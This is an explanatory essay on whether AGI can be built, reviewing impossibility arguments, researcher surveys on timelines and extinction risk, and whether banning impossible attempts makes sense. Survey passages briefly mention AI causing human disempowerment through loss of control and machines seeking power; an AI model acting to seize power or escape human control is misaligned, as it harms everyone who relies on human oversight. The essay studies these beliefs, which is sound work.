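Hirahara showed that the puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists because they believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, or roughly that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Since Hirahara's proof uses random choices, the theorem strictly needs the slightly stronger assumption that even methods that use random choices cannot solve every problem in NP quickly.

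The theorem does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The refutation, which Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, shows that 3-SAT takes less than exponential time but not that it is tractable, so P versus NP remains open and the theorem stands. Results that did assume ETH have lost their support, including those in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which came out three months before the refutation.

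The end of ETH makes it harder to say how long an intractable problem must take to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues write that any attempt to reach human-level complexity will consume an "astronomical" amount of resources, but NP-hardness alone doesn't establish that. A problem that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps counts as intractable, yet at *n* = 1,000 it needs about 3 billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. If it takes 2*ⁿ* steps instead, the number of steps at the same *n* has 302 digits. ETH was a standard reason to expect hard problems to be closer to 2*ⁿ*. Even the slower growth makes a problem infeasible by *n* = 1,000,000, but nobody knows how large *n* has to be to describe the situations people deal with.

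The puzzle's difficulty also depends on the length limit *K*. Hirahara notes that it is easy to find a rule that fits the puzzle's data, by a method much like solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a short program can express the rule. An engineer who allowed a somewhat longer program could therefore fit the same data, and companies building AI do not insist on the shortest program that works. Without a length limit, theorists can still show that some simple functions are impossible to learn quickly, but they have to assume that certain codes are secure. Hirahara describes serious obstacles to deriving the same result from NP-hardness.

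### Whether human behaviour is hard to learn

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues change what they mean by data halfway through the argument for their theorem. When they introduce Ingenia's problem, the data are records of human behaviour, but in the proof the same symbol stands for any data that a computer can generate quickly. They have therefore shown that every fast learning method fails on some data, but not that human behaviour is an example of such data.

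Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, but the conclusion becomes that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs, which researchers did in 2012. The same reasoning would also show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

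If a problem is intractable, no method solves every case quickly, but particular cases may still be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of logic problems such as 3-SAT, which are intractable in general if P ≠ NP but easy when each condition involves only two variables. People routinely solve cases of NP-hard problems. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits that would follow from P = NP.

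There are good reasons to think human behaviour is one of the easier cases to learn. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see and say is full of regularities. Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in leanings that suit some kinds of data better than others. Image classifiers succeeded partly because their design suited photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that a bias suited to human behaviour as a whole may not exist, or that people may never find it, but says no one has proved this.

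One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is impossible to learn from data. For example, people can use pen and paper to carry out algorithms that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the results. Guerzhoy replies that records of the intermediate steps might make the learning much easier. No program can learn to predict the result of encrypting a message with a secret random key, but another person couldn't either, so a machine could share this limitation and still be as intelligent as a human.

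These objections seem decisive against the claim to have a formal proof about AGI. They don't show that AGI is possible, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij's group that nobody has proved it inevitable. The reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Evolution is a physical process that produced people, so if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, either P = NP or evolution was almost unimaginably lucky. This argument counts against the broader statement by van Rooij and colleagues that there is "no way to proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, since evolution did not use records of human behaviour.

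Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to present systems, which they call "decoys". They claim that these systems miss even Ingenia's low standard, and that they stop seeming human-like under rigorous tests. The first claim is hard to believe of language models. A program that printed random letters would almost never answer a question sensibly, but language models answer most ordinary questions sensibly. A rigorous test may reveal many mistakes without showing that a model does no better than chance. The theorem could still hold for situations far more complicated than anyone has tested, but then it is not evidence about today's models.

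### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, that human intelligence comes from a complex system, and that nobody can make an adequate model of such a system. Their argument does not depend on computing time, because more computing power would not help without such a model to run.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system is more than a complicated one. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven features that such a system must have. For instance, it draws on a steady supply of energy, so it does not settle into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings also keeps changing, and tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

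Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the book in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, putting most weight on another feature, non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a coin flip multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has about half a percent of the original stake.

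Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar weakness. Training reduces a model's errors on past examples, but low error on those reliably predicts low error on future examples only if both come from the same distribution. They think human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations without precedent. Doing very well in training therefore doesn't guarantee how a model will behave afterward.

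But a model without a guarantee may still work. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They also hold that the mind is entirely material. By their own account, then, at least one physical system can handle an unpredictable world, so they have to explain why a computer could not.

Landgrebe and Smith consider a reply based on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They answer that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. That is a strong objection to copying a particular brain. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the brain's possible paths and could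 not forecast an open environment. This is less convincing, since a simulated brain would only have to cope with its environment as well as the original does.

### Rapaport's objection

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, questions whether AGI requires such a model. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes emulating a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating what it does. A simulation can use a different method from the brain's, just as two programs can sort the same list in different ways. He thinks most AI researchers want a machine whose intelligence falls somewhere within the human range and don't mind if it works differently from a brain.

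The machine doesn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof could provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that a sensible standard would be fewer serious accidents. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and they may have to, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act.

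Rapaport also finds that the book sometimes uses "cannot" to mean that no method known today can model complex systems, and sometimes to mean that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger claim and compare it to Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they have no equivalent proof. They argue instead that a solution would take a bigger breakthrough than the invention of calculus, and they cite eminent physicists who thought it impossible. Rapaport observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

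In the 2026 defence, Landgrebe and Smith insist that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they also describe their claim as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the right models. Repeated failure to obtain something in practice is a reason to expect more failure, but it does not prove that success is impossible.

Engineers may not need mathematical models to build AGI. Saba notes in *AI without Fear* that people can build systems whose behaviour they can't model mathematically, such as a program that rewrites itself while it runs. Language models are another example, since their makers have no equation for predicting what one will say.

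### What the authors want done about AGI

The two groups have very different attitudes to AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues close by warning against the idea that we "can or should" try to engineer human-like thought. Their theorem addresses only whether we can. Their main reason for saying we should not is that scientists who mistake decoys for minds end up with an impoverished picture of human thought. They also mention the badly paid workers behind supposedly automated systems. They call on cognitive scientists to work differently but do not propose a law.

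Landgrebe and Smith gave their book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. In their 2026 defence, they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction, and they say language models are effective for writing software if people review the results carefully. They are sure AGI will never exist and don't object to the tools that companies build while trying to create it, so they have no reason to want it banned.

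### From a proof to a credence

Sceptics about technology have a mixed record. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) concedes that they were wrong about space flight, but reports that Landgrebe and Smith think their own case is different because it is mathematical. But a mathematical argument makes its conclusion certain only if its assumptions are true, and both arguments depend on assumptions about people and machines that cannot be proved mathematically.

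Suppose someone is 90% sure that a proof's assumptions fit the real world, and thinks there is an even chance that somebody will build AGI if they don't. That person should give AGI a probability of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Someone persuaded by Guerzhoy might be only 10% sure that the assumptions fit. Their probability should be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, so the proof would have lowered it by just five percentage points.

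How well the theorem applies also depends on what AGI means. Ingenia's program has to do what people do, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at valuable work. A chess program can beat every human player without playing like any of them, and it can improve by playing against itself rather than copying human games. Superintelligence is even further from imitation. Even a flawless proof that nobody can build a program that imitates people would therefore not rule out much of what halt advocates fear.

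In their paper on the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues call human-like AI "astronomically unlikely" within the next few decades or so, but van Rooij told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that creating AGI with human-level cognition is impossible. The difference matters because a person who gives AGI a probability of exactly zero can never revise it. The standard rule for updating probabilities multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

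Landgrebe and Smith treat evidence as relevant to their thesis. They admit that flaws in existing tests of AI don't prove it, and they predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests that use material absent from their training. If failure on such tests would support their thesis, success has to count against it, at least a little. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, on which AI scores rose steeply in 2026, are close to the tests they describe. They could fairly answer that a puzzle with fixed rules is not a complex system, but then they should name a test that would change their minds.

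## What surveys show about researchers' beliefs

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys expect machines to overtake people at most kinds of work this century, and many think the result could be catastrophic. Outright disbelief in AGI therefore seems to be a minority view in the field as a whole. It is unknown whether this is also true among AI-ethics critics, because nobody appears to have published a survey of them on this question.

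### Whether and when

The best recent evidence on feasibility comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

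The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%. The panel then gave dates on the assumption that AGI arrives. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional on AGI arriving, an expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. The chance would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

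The remaining 20% includes outcomes that don't require AGI to be impossible: the machine arrives after 2100, it costs too much to run, a worldwide ban works, or a panel cannot agree on whether a machine qualifies as AGI. The median expert therefore presumably puts the probability that nobody could ever build AGI well below 20%.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. It mostly asks about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than "AGI", and defines this as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023 gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the dates describe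 what they think is possible if nobody stops development. The project collected its next round of answers in 2024 and released them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for a 50% chance was around 2060 in 2022 and later fell to 2047, so the expected date has moved later and then earlier.

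Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first paper from the institute's panel, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Within about a year, AI had solved one, Navier–Stokes, and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

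Experts also seem to have underestimated progress in software. The evaluation organization METR measures the longest tasks that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how many hours the tasks would take a human expert. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If experts underestimate progress over a few months, the dates they give for AGI may also be too late, although AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software.

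### Whether current methods will be enough

People who doubt AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which questioned 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of them worked in universities and 19% in companies. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the result as a sign of growing scepticism about building ever larger models.

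The AAAI result is evidence only about whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI. A researcher could consistently tell the AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work and tell the Forecasting Research Institute that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century. LeCun's position is roughly of this kind. The result also depends on what respondents count as a current approach. Someone who counts every new training technique as a new approach could still agree with the 76% after AGI had arrived.

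In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents also preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% held this preference and doubted that scaling would produce AGI, since 76% had expressed that doubt (76 + 77 − 100 = 53). Holding both views is much weaker than believing that nobody can build AGI and nobody should, because these respondents may expect another method to work, and a person can rank safety above AGI while hoping to get both.

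### How dangerous researchers think it is

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the 1,321 people who answered the simplest version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that this share was over half in the 2024 survey. He adds that 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

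Researchers disagree widely around these averages. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. When language models were asked the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, so polling chatbots would be a poor substitute for polling researchers. Murphy and colleagues found a similar spread in their panel's forecasts on many subjects. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

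Many researchers, whether optimistic or pessimistic overall, see some chance of the opposite extreme. In a 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The usual objection to these figures is that worried people are more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the project wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023 and 15% responded. If none of the other 85% gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the proportion of researchers who did would be under 8%, not around half. The project tried to prevent this bias by offering payment and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who began answering, 95% reached the final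 page, so few people can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction.

AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the result, but it also means that some of the answers were guesses. AI Impacts says the figures are rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

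### How the wording changes the answers

Researchers can look like believers or sceptics depending on what they are answering:

| Question | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Median 80% |
| Will they agree by 2039? | The same experts | About 20%, calculated from the medians |
| Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | AAAI, 475 people | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
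| When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | AI Impacts, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| When could machines fully take over every occupation? | AI Impacts, 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the last two answers is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of separate exercises, while "every occupation" makes them picture a surgeon or a teacher. Someone could cite the same survey for either "human-level AI by 2047" or "human-level AI not until next century".

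Comparing surveys is harder still. The institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to cost five times as much as a human worker, whereas AI Impacts' definition requires a machine to do everything more cheaply than a human. In those respects the institute's milestone is easier, so it should come sooner. But its experts gave it about a 40% chance by 2050, while AI Impacts' respondents gave the harder milestone a 50% chance by 2047. The surveys asked different people, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

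The extinction questions have the same problem. In one 2023 version, respondents estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, double the median for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be a more probable cause than all of them combined. Each version went to a different, randomly chosen group, and naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

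A chart of combined forecasts can't show how many researchers think AGI is impossible. AI Impacts asks some people how likely a milestone is by a given year, and asks others in which year it will reach a given probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement calls. The usual curves climb towards 100% over time, so they represent the belief that AGI will probably never happen as a belief that it will happen extremely late.

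The institute's practice of asking panellists about one another has caused confusion too. It asked the experts to estimate what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, an online announcement of the panel's first results, originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, despite being sure that most of the panel would reject that description.

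### Who gets asked

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median estimate was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The main reason is probably that people who attend an event about existential risk tend to be worried about it, but the organizers had also added a note about AI development being "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed since the original survey.

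*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the technology, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

In a February 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The group is small and the figures cover only those who agreed to publication, but the results fit the description of halt advocates.

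Severin Field tried to explain such differences in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument about why machines might seek power. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. They may be unworried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may have skipped the arguments because the subject seemed far-fetched.

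A broader group of experts showed less sign of two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities, a typical concern of safety researchers, got 21.6%. Experts who worry about concentrated power may agree with AI-ethics critics about AI companies, whatever they think about AGI.

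### The missing survey of AI-ethics researchers

None of these surveys measures what AI-ethics researchers as a group believe about whether AGI is feasible. AI Impacts recruits researchers who have published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. It does not recruit from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Some ethics researchers also publish at the venues it covers and may have taken part, but the project does not report their answers separately.

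A still larger survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), does not solve the problem. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London questioned AI researchers, and AI Impacts says their sample was 53% larger than its own in 2023, which would make it about 4,250 people. But AI Impacts also puts the response rate at 4% and says the team apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is judging a rival, but a 4% response rate would leave a lot of room for bias. In any case, a sample of AI researchers in general cannot show how the ethics camp differs from the rest.

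Beliefs about AGI probably differ between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, because the two fields have little contact. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship at twelve large conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, and about 5% of the papers accounted for most of the links between them. Researchers who rarely work together can easily hold different beliefs about AGI without noticing how common the other belief is.

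Without a survey of the ethics camp, the evidence about its beliefs comes from its best-known writers, such as Bender, Hanna and Gebru, who may be unrepresentative. A researcher who studies racial bias in hiring software doesn't need an opinion about AGI, and may think it quite likely but less urgent than bias.

Existing policy questions would also fail to identify people who think that nobody can build AGI and that nobody should try. Field asked participants, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The options, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. A person who thinks AGI is impossible and the attempt harmful would have to choose "never", as would someone who thinks AGI is five years away and will kill everyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems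 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That majority could likewise include both people who expect AGI and people who think it is impossible.

A better survey would recruit authors from FAccT and AIES as well as safety researchers and AI researchers in general, and put the same questions to all of them:

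- Is the term "AGI" clear enough for you to answer questions about it? If not, what is wrong with it?
- Under a stated definition, how likely is it that people could ever build AGI by any method, if nobody stopped them? (Zero is an allowed answer.)
- How likely is it by 2040, and how likely is it that larger versions of current systems will be enough?
- Should companies try to build it, and should governments forbid them to?
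- Would your answer about a ban change if you became convinced that AGI was possible, or that it was impossible?

The first question is needed because a critic who thinks the term is meaningless might otherwise discard the questionnaire or write "0%", which would wrongly count as a forecast. The survey should also give randomly chosen groups different definitions, to measure how much the answers depend on them. The last question matters most. If most critics said their view of a ban would stay the same either way, their opposition to AGI would not depend on whether anyone can build it.

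## Whether it makes sense to forbid the impossible

Someone can believe that nobody will ever build AGI and still want to forbid people from trying, because people can try to do something impossible as long as they think they might succeed. In 1404 the English Parliament made it a felony to multiply gold or silver by alchemy. No alchemist could do this, but many tried, and the law stayed in force until 1689.

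Parliament seems to have feared that an alchemist would succeed and become rich enough to threaten the Crown. Anyone who is sure that the AI companies will fail to build AGI needs a different reason to stop them.

### Three demands

"Nobody should build AGI" can express three different demands. A person may want AGI never to exist, want companies to stop trying to build it, or want to forbid particular activities involved in trying, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

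| Demand | If AGI is impossible | If "AGI" has no definite meaning | If AGI is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should never exist | Nobody has to do anything | Nobody can tell what should not exist | People have to prevent it |
| Nobody should try to build AGI | Companies would have to change course | Companies cannot tell what counts as trying | Companies would have to change course |
| Nobody should do certain listed things | Companies would have to stop doing them | The same | The same |

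Someone who is certain that AGI is impossible, and only wants it never to exist, already has what they want. In the standard formal logic of obligation, every logical truth ought to be true. If AGI were a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor, then it ought not to exist, but this would be as trivial as saying that there ought to be no married bachelors. A demand to stop trying to build AGI is not trivial, because several companies are trying now.

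Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. This principle is compatible with forbidding AGI, since every company can refrain from building it. On a stricter principle, people have a duty only if they could also violate it, so if AGI is impossible, companies have no duty to refrain from creating it. They could still have a duty not to try, because they could violate that duty by trying.

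The demand does sound odd, though. A park sign that reads "Do not feed the unicorns" would make visitors wonder whether the park has unicorns, even though it doesn't state that it does. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such effects by noting that listeners assume people have a reason for what they say. The usual reason to forbid something is that somebody might do it. Grice also noticed that speakers can cancel a suggestion of this kind. "Nobody can build AGI, but the attempt wastes electricity, so stop trying" is a clear sentence. It would contradict itself if "nobody should build AGI" logically implied that somebody could.

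### If "AGI" has no definite meaning

Critics who think "AGI" has no definite meaning are in a worse position to oppose building it than those who think AGI is impossible. A company that promises not to work on a faster-than-light spaceship knows what to avoid. But if the promise covers something undefined, neither the company nor a judge could tell what would break it.

If these critics borrow a definition from the company they want to stop, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, they accept that at least one definition of AGI is clear enough to use. They also can't borrow one from Meta, whose chief executive says he has no short definition.

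They could instead ask companies to stop doing what they now do in the name of AGI. That demand has some content, because anyone can see that the companies train ever larger models, build data centres and let AI systems carry out AI research. But a company could escape the demand by renaming its goal, and Meta already prefers to talk about "superintelligence". The demand would also force a start-up to close if it advertised an ordinary product, such as a calendar app, as a step towards AGI.

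The obvious solution is for critics to list the activities they oppose. Each item on the list then needs its own justification. Electricity use might justify a limit on data centres, for example, but it wouldn't justify forbidding a small model that writes computer code. This concession seems reasonable, but a critic who makes it is no longer asking for a ban on AGI.

### Impossible attempts in law

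Criminal courts have argued since at least the 1860s about people who attempt crimes they cannot complete. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). A man offered Shivpuri £1,000 to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass on the packages inside. Officers arrested him in November 1982 with one of the packages, and he confessed to dealing in what he believed was heroin or cannabis. Laboratory analysis then showed that the powder was snuff or something equally harmless, but a jury still convicted him of attempting to handle illegal drugs.

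He appealed and lost. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of attempting an offence even if the facts make the offence impossible. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to commit it and did something "more than merely preparatory". If the defendant was mistaken about the facts, the court judges their intent as if the facts had been what they believed.

The Lords had ruled differently a year earlier. In *Anderton v Ryan* they acquitted a woman who had bought a video recorder she wrongly believed was stolen, because buying a recorder is "objectively innocent". They overruled that decision in Shivpuri's case, where Lord Bridge, who had written one of the two main opinions in the woman's favour, said he had been wrong. He reasoned that every failed attempt is innocent if one ignores what the person meant to do. He gave the example of a man who plunges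 a knife into a bolster, a long pillow, which is attempted murder if he believes it is his enemy asleep in bed but innocent if he knows it is a bolster.

The American Law Institute reached a similar result in *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, part of a model statute it published in 1962. Under this section, courts judge the defendant's conduct by the circumstances "as he believes them to be". The defendant must also have taken a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the criminal purpose, such as lying in wait for a victim. People who completely and voluntarily give up an attempt have a defence, but not if they are only waiting for a better moment. By that standard, a company that paused until its safety methods improved would not have given up trying to build AGI.

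The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe has defended a general principle behind such rules: if the state may rightly punish some kind of conduct, it may also rightly punish an attempt at it. He argues that people who attempt a crime have committed themselves to every part of it. Whether they succeed can depend on something they don't control, such as what someone else put in the suitcase. Critics have faulted his argument for the principle, but the principle itself is plausible.

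Applying this principle to AGI requires a belief about what AGI would be like. Shivpuri did wrong because dealing in heroin is wrong, so on this ground trying to build AGI would be wrong only if building it would be. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can still believe that building it would be wrong, just as someone can think that no machine will ever read minds and also that no government should be allowed to have one that could. People who think the term "AGI" is meaningless can't use the principle, because they can't describe what would count as success for the companies.

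### Fake heroin and voodoo

Shivpuri failed because he had the wrong powder. Heroin exists, and a man willing to distribute it would probably succeed with the next suitcase, so convicting him protects people from a real danger. But if nobody can ever build AGI, the companies trying to build it will fail next time too.

A closer comparison may be with a person who tries to kill by magic. In a Pennsylvania case in 1933, Justice Maxey wrote that he could not imagine an American court convicting a voodoo doctor of attempted murder for putting a curse on somebody. Some lawyers would write this exception into the statute. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, in its *First Draft of Report No. 7* (2017), proposed that a person be guilty of an impossible attempt only if the conduct was "reasonably adapted" to committing the offence. In *Criminal Attempts*, the philosopher Antony Duff considers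 whether some impossible attempts should not be crimes. He thinks of an attempt as a kind of attack, and on that view someone who sticks pins in a doll is too far out of touch with reality to have attacked anyone.

The reason AGI is supposed to be impossible determines whether trying to build it is more like handling fake heroin or sticking pins in a doll. If language models will never reach AGI but another method would, the companies resemble Shivpuri, because they have the money, staff and intention to try again with something better. But if no machine could ever be an AGI, they resemble the voodoo doctor, and the law of attempts gives little reason to stop them. The people who are surest that AGI is impossible therefore get the least help from this comparison, and they need to show that the attempt itself does damage.

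### Perpetual motion, lasers and clones

Perpetual motion machines are an impossible project that does no such damage, and no government has bothered to ban work on them. Physics rules out a machine that runs forever without a source of energy, but inventors still try to build one. The US patent office can simply ask to see a working model, and an inventor who takes money from investors under false pretences may be guilty of fraud, whatever the machine was supposed to do. If thousands of inventors were using as much electricity as a large city, a government might well restrict them without believing that their machines could work.

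Lawmakers can also forbid people to pretend they can do the impossible, instead of forbidding the attempt. Britain's Witchcraft Act of 1735 ended prosecutions for witchcraft and made it a crime to pretend to have magical powers. A critic who considers AGI a fantasy could similarly demand, for instance, that companies stop promising it to investors and governments. This demand fits the critic's beliefs better than a ban on AGI, but it would not stop a company that kept quiet about its aims.

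Halt advocates often point to technologies that governments banned before anyone had used them widely. In 1995 governments agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The weapons were clearly feasible, since a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one. The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer such weapons, but it does not forbid research on them.

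Human cloning is a better precedent, because nobody knew whether it would work. In 1997 researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell and the only live lamb from 277 attempts. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits "any intervention seeking to create" a human being genetically identical to another. The word "seeking" means that a doctor who tried and failed would still break the rule. The rule is also clear about what it forbids, because a laboratory can check whether two people have the same genes.

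Neither ban is a precedent for forbidding something that lawmakers believed to be impossible. European governments acted on cloning because they thought it might work. But the cloning protocol does show that a government can forbid an attempt without settling whether it would succeed, which helps opponents of AGI who are unsure whether it is achievable more than those who are certain it is not.

### The argument from the builders' own beliefs

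Some AI executives say that their work might end in disaster. Their critics can use this against them without sharing the belief:

1. The leaders of a company believe that their work has a substantial chance of killing everyone, or of causing some comparable disaster.
2. They carry on anyway, without a good enough justification and without the consent of the people they believe they are endangering.
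3. It is wrong to do what you believe exposes other people to such a risk, unless you have a good enough justification, even if your belief turns out to be false.
4. The leaders are therefore acting wrongly, whether or not anyone can build AGI.

If somebody pointed a revolver at a stranger, believing that one of its four chambers was loaded, and pulled the trigger, most people would think the act appalling. They would still think so if the revolver turned out to be a replica that could not fire, so that the stranger had never been in danger.

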